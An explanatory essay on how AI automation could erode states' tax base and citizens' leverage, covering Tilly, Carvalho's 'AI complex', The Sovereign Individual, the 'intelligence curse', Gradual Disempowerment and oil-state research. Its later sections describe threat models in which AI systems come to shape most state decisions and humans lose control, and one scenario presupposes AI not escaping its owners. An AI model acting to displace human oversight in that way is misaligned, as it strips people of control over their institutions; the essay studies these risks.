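# Whether AI automation would weaken the economic role of states, and how states could keep it

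## What states do in an economy and what they need from it

A state is an organisation that governs a territory and controls, more or less successfully, the main means of force within it. It also has a large economic role. It taxes, pays for schools and hospitals, decides who may trade in what, and enforces property rights and contracts through courts and police. It can do these things partly because firms and citizens need them done, and it depends on those firms and citizens for money and staff.

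Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken those ties. The owner of machines that do nearly every kind of work might have less need for public services, trade with outsiders and perhaps public protection. A government that drew its income from such machines might need its population less. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how likely either change is and what governments could do in advance to keep their role.

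### The functions at issue

Five economic functions matter here.

- States raise revenue, mostly by taxing.
- They provide services such as schools, health care, roads and pensions, or pay others to provide them.
- They set the terms of trade, in the everyday sense: tariffs, product standards, licences, and rules on which goods, firms and money may cross a border.
- They enforce property and contracts. A court decides who owns a building or whether a supplier broke an agreement, and officials carry out the ruling against an unwilling loser.
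- They keep order at home and defend the territory against attack from outside.

State capacity is a government's practical ability to raise revenue, deliver services and enforce its rules. Economic theory has often taken it for granted. Besley and Persson point out in *Origins of State Capacity* that the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard mathematical account of a market economy, implicitly assumes a government that enforces contracts perfectly.

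The functions differ greatly in cost. Between October 2025 and July 2026 the US federal government spent $6,284 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Most of the money went to households, with about 60 per cent spent on Social Security (the public pension scheme), Medicare (health insurance for the old), other health programmes and income support. Defence took 13 per cent and the administration of justice 1.4 per cent. State and local governments pay for most American schools, police and courts, so the federal accounts understate spending on those. Even so, the courts that uphold a company's title and contracts, which it would miss first, appear to be among the cheaper things a government supplies.

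### Dependence in both directions

A company that builds a data centre needs secure title to the land, enforceable contracts with suppliers, roads to the site, educated engineers, and protection from thieves and saboteurs. Private substitutes already exist for some of these, including guards, commercial arbitration and in-house training. But arbitration is effective largely because courts will enforce the rulings, and the law limits what guards can do.

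In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) adopted a definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. On that view, a property right has value because other holders of power will back it, regardless of what the owner can defend alone.

States need staff as well as economic activity to tax. Tilly observed that no monarch ruling more than a small city-state could govern with his armed force alone, or afford enough professional officials to reach the ordinary citizen. European governments before the French Revolution therefore ruled through local magnates, who collaborated but could also join a rebellion. Governments later replaced the magnates with their own officials and police, and so came to depend on a much larger body of employees.

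Consent is harder to measure, but tax collection gives some idea of it. The US federal government took in $3,320 billion from October 2025 to April 2026, and about two thirds of that ($2,228 billion) was withheld income and payroll taxes, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). An employer or other payer deducts withheld taxes before the money reaches the person who owes them. The government thus relies on millions of private employers to collect its taxes, mostly without dispute.

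However, a firm that stops using public roads and public schools still owes its taxes. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines taxes in *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) as compulsory and "unrequited" payments, meaning that the benefits a payer receives are not normally in proportion to the payment. So a firm could stop needing the state and still be subject to it, as long as the state could make it pay.

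### Why rulers bargained with taxpayers

Tilly notes that until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live on revenue from royal property and to levy taxes only for war, and that it was mainly war that pushed taxes up afterwards. A ruler who wanted to hold off rivals had to extract money, men and food from the population, which required tax offices, courts and account-keepers. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions: "guarantees of rights, representative institutions, courts of appeal". The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled this bargain formally in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985). In their model, a government in search of revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people it taxes so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers may gain more from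 the bargain the more mobile their assets are, so a merchant who can ship his capital to another port may gain more than a farmer, who cannot move his field.

The scholars behind this account acknowledge some of its limits. Tilly presented his argument as tentative, with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He compared early states to protection rackets and attributed the concessions they made to resistance rather than a social contract. In Bates and Lien's model, particular groups within the private sector can gain control over policy, which falls well short of democracy. In *Tax and the Governance Dividend*, Moore (2023) judges the broad claim that dependence on general taxation makes governments more responsive "probably valid" over the long run of history, but adds that governments can also use their control over collection to divide their citizens. With these qualifications,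 the account still supports the claim that people have leverage over a government when it needs their payments and they can make those payments hard to collect.

States once raised much less tax under that bargain. *Weak States And Steady States* (2016) cites estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom raised an average of around 12 per cent of GDP in tax in about 1910 and around 46 per cent by 2000. The US figures are 8 and 30 per cent.

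### Where the money comes from now

Tax revenue in OECD countries averaged 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, the highest average on record. The United States collected 25.6 per cent. The OECD (2025) attributed the record to taxes on labour, as governments raised effective rates to meet spending pressures.

| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 |
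| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Value added tax | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| All other taxes | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Personal income tax falls on more than wages. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) split it by type of income for 29 countries. Tax on employees' pay averaged 6.0 per cent of GDP, out of 8.6 per cent for all personal income tax. The rest came from pensions and benefits, self-employment and, least of all, capital. If that share, about seven tenths, holds across the OECD, tax on employees' pay and social security contributions together supply a little over two fifths of all tax revenue in an average member country. This is a rough estimate, since the split omits nine members. It also excludes taxes on consumption, which bring in another 31 per cent of revenue, much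 of which people pay out of wages.

Published estimates of labour's share of US federal tax revenue range from about three quarters to 85 per cent, depending on what they count. The higher figure is the sum of payroll taxes, which brought in about 36 per cent of federal revenue in 2023, and individual income tax, which brought in about 49 per cent. But roughly a fifth of individual income tax falls on business and investment income. Subtracting that part leaves about three quarters of federal revenue, which matches the share Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give in *The future of tax policy*. Their figure still includes tax on retirement income.

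The shares were similar in the ten months to July 2026, when individual income taxes and social insurance receipts made up 87 per cent of federal revenue and corporate income tax made up 6.5 per cent. Excluding income tax on business and investment income lowers the 87 per cent to about 76 per cent, assuming that such income still accounts for a fifth of income tax. The 87 per cent total is more reliable than the separate figures for income tax and social insurance. According to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), the Treasury cannot tell withheld income tax from withheld payroll tax when the money arrives, so it has to estimate the split.

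American government as a whole relies less on taxing work than the federal government does, because states and localities draw heavily on property and sales taxes. If the same fifth is deducted from the personal income tax in the table, labour supplies somewhat more than half of all US taxes.

Other sources of income matter less or are less dependable. US customs duties reached $190 billion between October 2025 and April 2026, up from $59 billion a year earlier. The government then had to refund tariffs, and by July the running total had dropped to $154 billion. Governments also borrow. The US deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, on a debt of more than $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lenders expect future taxes to cover the interest, so borrowing delays a government's reliance on its tax base (the income,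 spending or property it taxes) but does not end it.

### Three degrees of automation

How much of this AI would disturb depends on how far automation goes, and three cases need separate names.

In partial automation, AI takes over many tasks, but people still earn a large part of national income by working. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, may fall, but wages remain a substantial tax base.

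In near-full automation, AI and robots do nearly all economically valuable work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, call machines with that ability transformative AI, a term other writers use for AI with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. People earn little from work, but they still own the machines and consume most of what the machines produce. This definition applies whether a few thousand shareholders own the machines or the whole population holds equal stakes.

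In full automation, AI systems do the work and also use a growing share of the output themselves. They might run companies on their own and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, so that little of it would go to people as wages or dividends, or be spent on consumer goods. This would require highly autonomous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Korinek and Lockwood treat the case as hypothetical but not implausible, and use it to stress-test tax systems.

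The three cases differ in their tax bases. Moving from partial to near-full automation removes most wage income, and moving to full automation shrinks human consumption as a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish only two stages. Their "Stage 1" begins with gradual displacement of workers and ends in an economy without labour, so it covers both partial and near-full automation. Their "Stage 2" is full automation. They also accept that demand for some goods and services made by people may survive even alongside extremely capable machines. If that demand were large enough, the economy would stay in partial automation however good the machines became.

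In late 2026 the world is fairly early in partial automation. The strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI, but people still do most physical work. Tax receipts show no collapse in wages so far. US withheld taxes from October 2025 to April 2026 were 3 per cent higher than a year before, though this figure is not adjusted for inflation, and changes in tax law also affect it.

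### Two separate questions

Whether private actors still need the state is a separate question from whether the state still needs its citizens. The two are easy to confuse because the same taxes, jobs and services now tie private actors, citizens and the state together. Automation could cut some of those ties and leave others in place.

A government that kept firm control of its AI companies and took a large share of their income could fund itself, and perhaps staff its offices and police, without much help from the population. It would resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on income that does not depend on its citizens' work, such as oil revenue. The companies would still depend on the government's courts and protection. If instead one company could produce its own chips and power, provide its own security, and prevent the government from taxing it, that company would have little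 need of the state. Without the company's taxes, the government would depend more than before on everyone else.

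## The view that AI owners could stop needing the state

Economists, essayists and investors have made several versions of the argument that AI owners could stop needing the state. AI owners are the people and companies that own the machines and control who may use them. As long as they need other people as workers, customers and guards, they have reasons to help pay for a society that keeps those people healthy, educated and reasonably content. On this view, advanced AI and robots would remove those needs one at a time.

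### Workers, customers and guards

AI owners would first stop needing people who think for a living. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that earlier machines mostly replaced heavy manual labour, which humans are not especially good at, so displaced workers could move into jobs that required more thought. If AI can do those jobs too, there may be few new tasks that only people can do. Carvalho quotes a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and collect the revenue. The main person still involved in such a business would be the owner of the $100,000.

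Robots would then do the same for physical work. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, argues that factory owners have always had to come to terms with their workers because machinery, though it can multiply each worker's output perhaps a thousandfold, produces nothing without them. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. Machines that work alone would remove owners' self-interested reason to provide for anyone else.

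The essay imagines about 10,000 people who own all the advanced AI and robots, because they alone control the computers that run the AI and they keep its code secret. These owners no longer hire anyone, but they could trade the goods their machines make with each other and "leave everyone else to fend for themselves". They would have no reason to change this arrangement, since outsiders could offer nothing that the machines did not already supply. The scenario also requires AI that can do the work without escaping its owners' control. AI at roughly human level or slightly below would fit, according to the discussion beneath the essay. In the same discussion, AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that states collect taxes by force and that owners themselves rely on legal title.

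Peter Frase's book *Four Futures* describes a harsher version, which Szetela summarises in a review. In it, automation has replaced workers but ecological damage has left resources scarce, so the rich live in well-supplied enclaves and see the poor as a danger.

Public services would lose their value to AI owners at about the same time as workers did. An employer who needs literate, healthy staff benefits from the taxes that pay for schools and hospitals. Carvalho argues that elites supported public education and health care partly for this reason. He also argues that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened production. An owner who employed no one would have neither motive. Ordinary people would still matter as customers, but only while they had money to spend. Owners who wanted medical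 research could fund it jointly and keep the results to themselves.

Force is the last thing owners would need other people for. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay in the business publication Quartz, argues that guns made military success depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, because a farmer could learn to use a gun in a couple of weeks, whereas a horse archer trained all his life. If autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale, that dependence ends. The essay describes "Robot Lords" who neither need nor fear the majority, refuse to pay taxes to support it, and have machines to guard their farms, mines and houses. This history is imprecise, and the essay acknowledges that printing, capitalism or the sailing ship may have done as much as the gun to free ordinary people. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another online essay, cites the precedent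 of rulers who recruited police from another ethnic group to make them more willing to use violence, and argues that autonomous weapons would make this possible on a larger scale.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has a say in politics if its members can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that others need. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and too poor to coordinate, while workers in industrial societies can both coordinate and withhold needed work. These workers could lose their leverage without mass unemployment. If they moved into jobs where the human touch is part of the product, such as therapy, teaching, craft brewing, podcasting or fitness instruction, they might earn good wages, but their strikes would not stop the lorries or the army. If that is right, AI owners could stop needing most people during partial automation,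 while wages still provided a large tax base.

The rule is hard to test. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, yet strikes in the other fifth can still paralyse the country, which fits the rule. But the essay concedes that on this reading nobody would see the effect until machines had taken over nearly all the vital work. The rule also applies to whoever commands the machines, whether a private owner or a government.

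### Carvalho's account of concentration and withdrawal

Carvalho gives the fullest version of the argument and presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for. In this account, governments and firms adapt to AI one step at a time, without looking far ahead, and nobody sets out to abolish democracy. Carvalho calls the argument speculative and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

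The path begins with Western governments, which need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care and want to stay ahead of China. They therefore exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, data protection and intellectual property. They also help to finance the companies, shield the leading ones from competition, and protect their models from theft. Advanced AI may be able to design new weapons of mass destruction, which no government would want to leave entirely under private control. Carvalho expects the leading companies to join the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the defence contractors in a single partnership, "the AI complex". The largest firms in this account therefore keep their ties to the state and merge with its security arm until the boundary between the two disappears.

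The partnership could then become what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole", absorbing energy, logistics and much else. Government backing lets AI companies raise money more cheaply than other firms, so they can buy up land, power supplies and chip makers. Suppliers and customers may also want to join the partnership, because its members face lighter rules and the state provides their security. Carvalho sees early signs of this in Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon has built a global logistics network and bought a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania for $650 million. Microsoft has agreed to buy fusion power from a company that hopes to deliver it by 2028. These purchases are consistent with the prediction, though large companies have often bought their suppliers without absorbing the economy.

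AI companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. A business that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise the price until it captures most of the gain. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The leading suppliers would have to act together, since otherwise the business would switch to a rival. This is one reason competition policy is central to Carvalho's remedies.

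If AI owners controlled the economy, they would also gain political power. The government would be losing income tax revenue just as more people needed support, so it would have to strike a deal with the AI sector on taxing profits and capital, and the sector would gain a say in how the money was spent. Companies could also punish opponents by cutting off their access to AI, or by quietly giving them a worse version, which would be hard to prove.

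This power would extend abroad. If AI does much of a country's office work, and robots perhaps its factory work, the American companies that control the AI could halt that work by withdrawing it, as a national strike would. The country's government would also struggle to tax those companies. An AI company can place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it, which leaves little local profit to tax.

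Much of this depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. Carvalho was writing days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-source model that gave people reason to think AI might become cheap. If anyone could run human-level AI cheaply, the leading companies would lose much of their power over other firms, and every country could have its own systems. Carvalho thought this would reduce the danger but not end it. Profits might shift to companies that build applications on the models, and people with capital and connections could still use cheap AI to stop depending on everyone else.

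Carvalho illustrates withdrawal with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, spends the proceeds on food, clothes, cooks, cleaners and gardeners, and pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. The family could instead convert the factory to build robots, which would do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. It would then have what it wants without buying or selling anything, so there would be no transactions for those taxes to apply to. If enough wealthy families did the same, GDP would stop being a useful measure of economic activity. In a footnote, Carvalho adds that an elite club might trade critical resources only among its members, much like the circle of 10,000.

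Even a feudal lord depended on more people than AI owners would in Carvalho's scenario. He needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to look after them. At the scenario's extreme, a tiny elite lives in "palace households" with its machines, and the rest of humanity is gone.

Carvalho also describes how human skills could decline while AI improves. In one example, a coding system that used to match the median competitor now beats 85 per cent of them, and a student who reads about it decides not to learn to code. If many students do the same, the system will outperform even more of the next generation, even if it doesn't improve further. Better surveillance could also make revolt less likely. Carvalho cites work by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases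 quell it. This is evidence that AI can make people easier to control, but the buyers were governments, so it supports the fear of a stronger state at least as well as the idea that private owners could do without one.

Carvalho's account describes two different kinds of owner. One is a company that can bring a country to a halt, but only while the country uses its AI, so it needs customers. The other is the family with the robot factory, which has no customers and therefore nobody to threaten. Carvalho treats the break between classes as independent of how concentrated the AI industry becomes, and leaves open when a company would give up power over a large economy to live apart from it.

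### *The Sovereign Individual* and what AI adds

An earlier prediction that the rich would escape the state was based on their mobility rather than their self-sufficiency. In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) argued that computers and encryption would break the nation state's hold over wealth. James Dale Davidson was an American anti-tax activist who ran investment newsletters, and William Rees-Mogg was a former editor of *The Times*. The book has been popular with some technology investors, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, who has called it the most influential book he has read.

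Davidson and Rees-Mogg start from how much can be gained by violence and how hard it is to use. A state can tax what it can threaten to seize, and for most of history wealth was largely in things that stayed in one place. People can move encrypted money anywhere, and those who earn a living with a laptop and a satellite link can move anywhere too. Governments would therefore have to compete for high earners and could no longer "charge more for their services than they are worth" to the people who paid for them. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were in effect predicting that tax would become a price that mobile people could refuse to pay by leaving.

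They expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70 per cent, small jurisdictions to prosper, and citizens to become customers of whichever government they chose. They also expected governments to fight back by printing money, confiscating property and even holding rich individuals to ransom. But they thought these methods would work only for a while, because private digital money would protect the wealthy from inflation and encryption would hide their transactions.

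The book's fiscal forecast has been wrong so far. In *Sovereign Nonsense*, a review written 25 years after the book, the economist Glen Weyl (2022) found that government revenue had hardly changed as a share of national income in rich countries. Governments had also just agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate, whereas the book had predicted tax competition. Weyl adds that Canada, Belgium and Italy, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected to break up, remain whole. Tax revenue in the OECD reached a record in 2024, two years after the review.

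AI would extend the independence that the book described. The sovereign individual of 1997 sold ideas to customers around the world and bought almost everything else from other people. They could choose between governments but still had to live under one, and they still needed nurses, builders and farmers. With capable AI and robots, the same person might produce at home what they once bought. The sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, see AI as the technology that could make exit routine for those able to use it. They also note that the book anticipated "low-cost automated agents" in place of stable jobs.

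AI weakens the 1997 argument in another respect, because a data centre and its power plant are easy for a government to find and as hard to move as the farmer's field in Bates and Lien's model of taxation. Owners can still move profits across borders on paper, however, as in Carvalho's example of the tax haven. Thiel drew a similar contrast in a preface to the 2020 edition, treating AI as a centralising technology that suits states and cryptocurrency as a technology for exiting them. "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian," he wrote. Gane and Burrows reply that Thiel's record does not fit the slogan, since he backed OpenAI and built Palantir on AI.

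An owner who avoids tax by moving needs another government willing to take him in on better terms. One who avoids it by producing what he needs himself can stay at home, but he must have enough land and energy and be able to keep them.

### Leaving, capturing or supplying the state

Accounts of AI owners no longer needing the state often conflate three outcomes: the owners leave the state, they capture it, or it comes to depend on them as suppliers.

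Owners leave the state when they stop using its services and stop paying for them, as the circle of 10,000 and the Robot Lords do. For this to happen, the machines have to make everything the owners want, including more machines, within the physical limits on self-supply. The AI has to keep obeying its owners, and they have to keep it to themselves, or outsiders could build their own and compete for the same land and minerals. The owners also have to defend their property against everyone else, including governments, without public courts or police. The mobile rich of *The Sovereign Individual* would not have to meet all these conditions, provided that their wealth stayed hard to find and governments kept competing for it.

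Carvalho's car-factory family has stopped making the transactions that the state taxes, but it could still rely on the state to recognise its title to the land and keep intruders off it. The family would be a free rider, needing the state but no longer contributing to it. This requires much less of the technology than full independence from the state would, but it assumes that governments keep taxing transactions and do not start taxing the land or the robots themselves.

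Owners who capture the state want it to stay strong, because they rely on courts to uphold their contracts, an army to protect their data centres, and rules to keep competitors out. Carvalho's AI complex is the clearest example. Gane and Burrows similarly describe the politics of Thiel and his allies as opposition to democratic accountability rather than to government itself. Owners could capture the state without being self-sufficient, but this scenario assumes that a few companies keep a lead that the government believes it cannot do without, that they can turn wealth and control over the tax base into policy, and that voters, courts and rival elites fail to stop them. The government might still collect plenty of tax. Like the rulers in Tilly's history, it would have to bargain with taxpayers, but there would be far fewer of them.

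A state can also come to depend on AI owners by buying from them. Gane and Burrows point to Palantir, whose contract with Britain's National Health Service began at £330 million and was later reported as potentially worth £500 million. They also cite a $30 million contract for an AI-based platform for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In their account, a company installs its system, the agency becomes locked in, and democratic oversight comes only afterwards. This can happen only if replacing the supplier is slow or expensive, few rivals can do the job, and the government does not build the capacity itself. Some version of it can happen without AGI, through software that governments already buy.

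Gane and Burrows trace shared ideas but do not claim to show that those ideas caused the contracts. Even if the agencies are as locked in as Gane and Burrows suggest, a company that depends on public contracts needs a government that can pay it. Contracts like Palantir's are therefore evidence that states may come to need AI owners, but weak evidence on whether the owners could do without the state.

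## The view that states will keep their income but stop needing their citizens

Automation could also leave states rich but their citizens without leverage over them. On this view, governments keep taxing AI companies, or own them, and public revenue stays steady or grows. But little of that revenue comes from citizens' work, so governments have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or give them a say. Two works from early 2025 argue this at length, and both compare the future state to countries that depend on oil revenue.

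### How a government could lose its reason to invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of online essays, argues that large organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens produce more, so it has a financial interest in schools, roads, honest courts and even free speech. These also raise living standards and give citizens the means to demand more.

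AI that could replace workers would undo this in stages. Companies would first stop hiring junior office staff, then lay off more senior people as the systems improved, and competition would push reluctant firms to follow. As wages shrank, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI companies and from the firms that supply them with land, energy and chips. A government could then raise future tax revenue by connecting a data centre to the grid, but not by training workers whom nobody would hire. Drago and Laine think a government that taxed its AI companies to give every citizen an income could fall behind rival governments.

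Some people expect jobs such as teaching to survive because customers will always want a human being. Drago and Laine accept that parents may go on preferring human teachers, but argue that the government would no longer gain anything by funding schools and that most parents would have no income to pay teachers themselves.

They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others. Oil yields a large economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to get the investment or work done, so whoever controls the wells can live on it without much help from anyone else. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and misrule account for much of that poverty,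 so the country is a weak example of the effect of mineral income alone.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, whereas AI would keep improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AI might do that work too.

Drago and Laine write that the curse will be taking hold when taxes on AI companies supply a share of government revenue similar to oil's in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). The United States is nowhere near that point, since corporate income tax from all industries supplies less than a tenth of federal revenue. The measure is also crude, because Norway has long since reached that level with oil and remains one of the best-governed countries in the world.

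### Taxes, soldiers and judges

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that depends less on money. It distinguishes between people's explicit influence over a state, through elections and public consultation, and their implicit influence. People have implicit influence because a government cannot function without their labour and cooperation, so it has to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The paper examines how AI would affect this implicit influence in three areas.

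Their argument about tax starts from Tilly's bargain between rulers and taxpayers. They add that even autocracies have had to educate their people and offer some rule of law to develop, and that in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy after two generations. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax, a government could neglect its people's skills without becoming poorer.

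A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population from which its soldiers and police come, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the authorities break up a protest movement before it could exert any pressure. A government could automate its police even while it still relied on wage taxes, so this part of the argument is relevant well before near-full automation.

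Finally, people draft the law, interpret it and decide how strictly to apply it. AI already helps with contracts and legal research, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine it writing statutes and deciding cases. Citizens would then have fewer officials to ask for leniency or common sense, and the law might grow too complicated for anyone to use without an AI adviser. This argument is the least convincing of the three, because most people already find the law too complicated to use without a lawyer, and a cheap AI adviser could leave them better off.

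This could happen without any government intending it. Governments that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind rival states, pay more for administration, and put up with staff who take bribes or build their own power bases. Kulveit and colleagues also expect benefits at first, including less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably and still vote, but AI systems shape most decisions and few people understand how. In "absolute disempowerment", the state pursues its own survival, treats people as an inconvenience, and leaves them struggling to keep basic freedoms. Drago and Laine expect humans to control powerful organisations for some time, so they mainly fear rulers who no longer need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that politicians would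 lose control as they came to rely on AI to write legislation and even to tell them what the existing law is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate how far a state's need for its people would have to fall before its behaviour changed. The best available evidence comes from states that found another source of income.

### What studies of oil states have found

Political scientists have studied rentier states since 1970, when Hossein Mahdavy used the term for governments, such as Iran's, that received large rents from abroad. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) gives three ways oil might keep a government authoritarian. Rulers with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the education and skilled work that tend to produce democratic movements.

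Ross tested the general claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy index that ran from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years before, and controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and yields little rent.

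The damage was greater in poor countries. In the model, a country of 20 million people with an oil field that produced $10 billion a year lost 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Ross found no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Taxation, the link closest to Drago and Laine's argument, explained only part of the pattern. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, but adding this tax share to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Ross also quoted John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountability. In Waterbury's view, heavy taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

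A larger problem is that, according to one of Ross's footnotes, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. The main result could therefore reflect other long-standing differences between countries with and without oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used this point to challenge the idea of a resource curse. They followed 53 resource-reliant countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Democracy declined as resource income rose in only eight countries. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider sample of 163 countries, with fixed effects, more oil income was associated with more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

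Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. Andersen and Ross also objected to treating two centuries as one period. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better contracts, and by one estimate raised their share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

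The timing fits the nationalisation explanation. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states. The result held with fixed effects, which answers the problem in the 2001 footnote. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

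Oil income had a modest effect on democracy. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 with the break set at 1980, and by 4.7 points with the break set at 1984. Oil explained about 3 per cent of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross consider such figures too low because their models combine dictatorships, where oil appears to matter, with democracies, where on average it may not.

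Later reviews disagree about how settled the question is. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, and cited a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that supported this finding. No authoritarian country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Studies of countries that were already democratic had conflicting results, and some found that oil made democracies more stable too. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical, citing large differences between regions and substantial evidence that there is no political resource curse.

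In Ross's 2001 survey of the subject, copper and other minerals looked as harmful to democracy as oil. By his 2015 survey, petroleum was the only resource that studies consistently linked to less democracy, and nobody had a well-tested explanation for the difference. If the pattern does not reliably extend from oil to copper, applying it to AI is a guess.

### Why some oil states serve their citizens

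Norway and Venezuela both depended heavily on oil in the 1990s, with fuel exports in 1995 worth 13 per cent of GDP in Norway and 19 per cent in Venezuela. The usual explanation for their different histories is that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, according to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, and by the time it found oil it had a competent civil service, working courts, little corruption and a press that watched the government. Venezuela's oil industry developed in the 1920s under a dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez, before the country had any of these. Norway was also much richer when the oil money arrived, which in Ross's 2001 model would have protected it.

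Research by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, gives this explanation some wider support. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela fits this explanation less well than people often assume, because it held competitive elections from 1958 until the end of the century, through the largest oil boom in its history, and its democracy broke down only afterwards.

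Norway also never stopped needing its taxpayers. If oil supplies 30 per cent of government revenue, much of the other 70 per cent comes from people who work. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can receive a windfall, save much of it in a public wealth fund and stay democratic. But it doesn't show how a democracy would behave if almost all its revenue came from a windfall.

Dictatorships with oil also differ from each other. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 of resource rents per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had held power since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from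 263 to 109, most people stayed extremely poor, and the president's circle kept the money.

People who apply the idea to AI sometimes overlook this variety. In *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's low child mortality.

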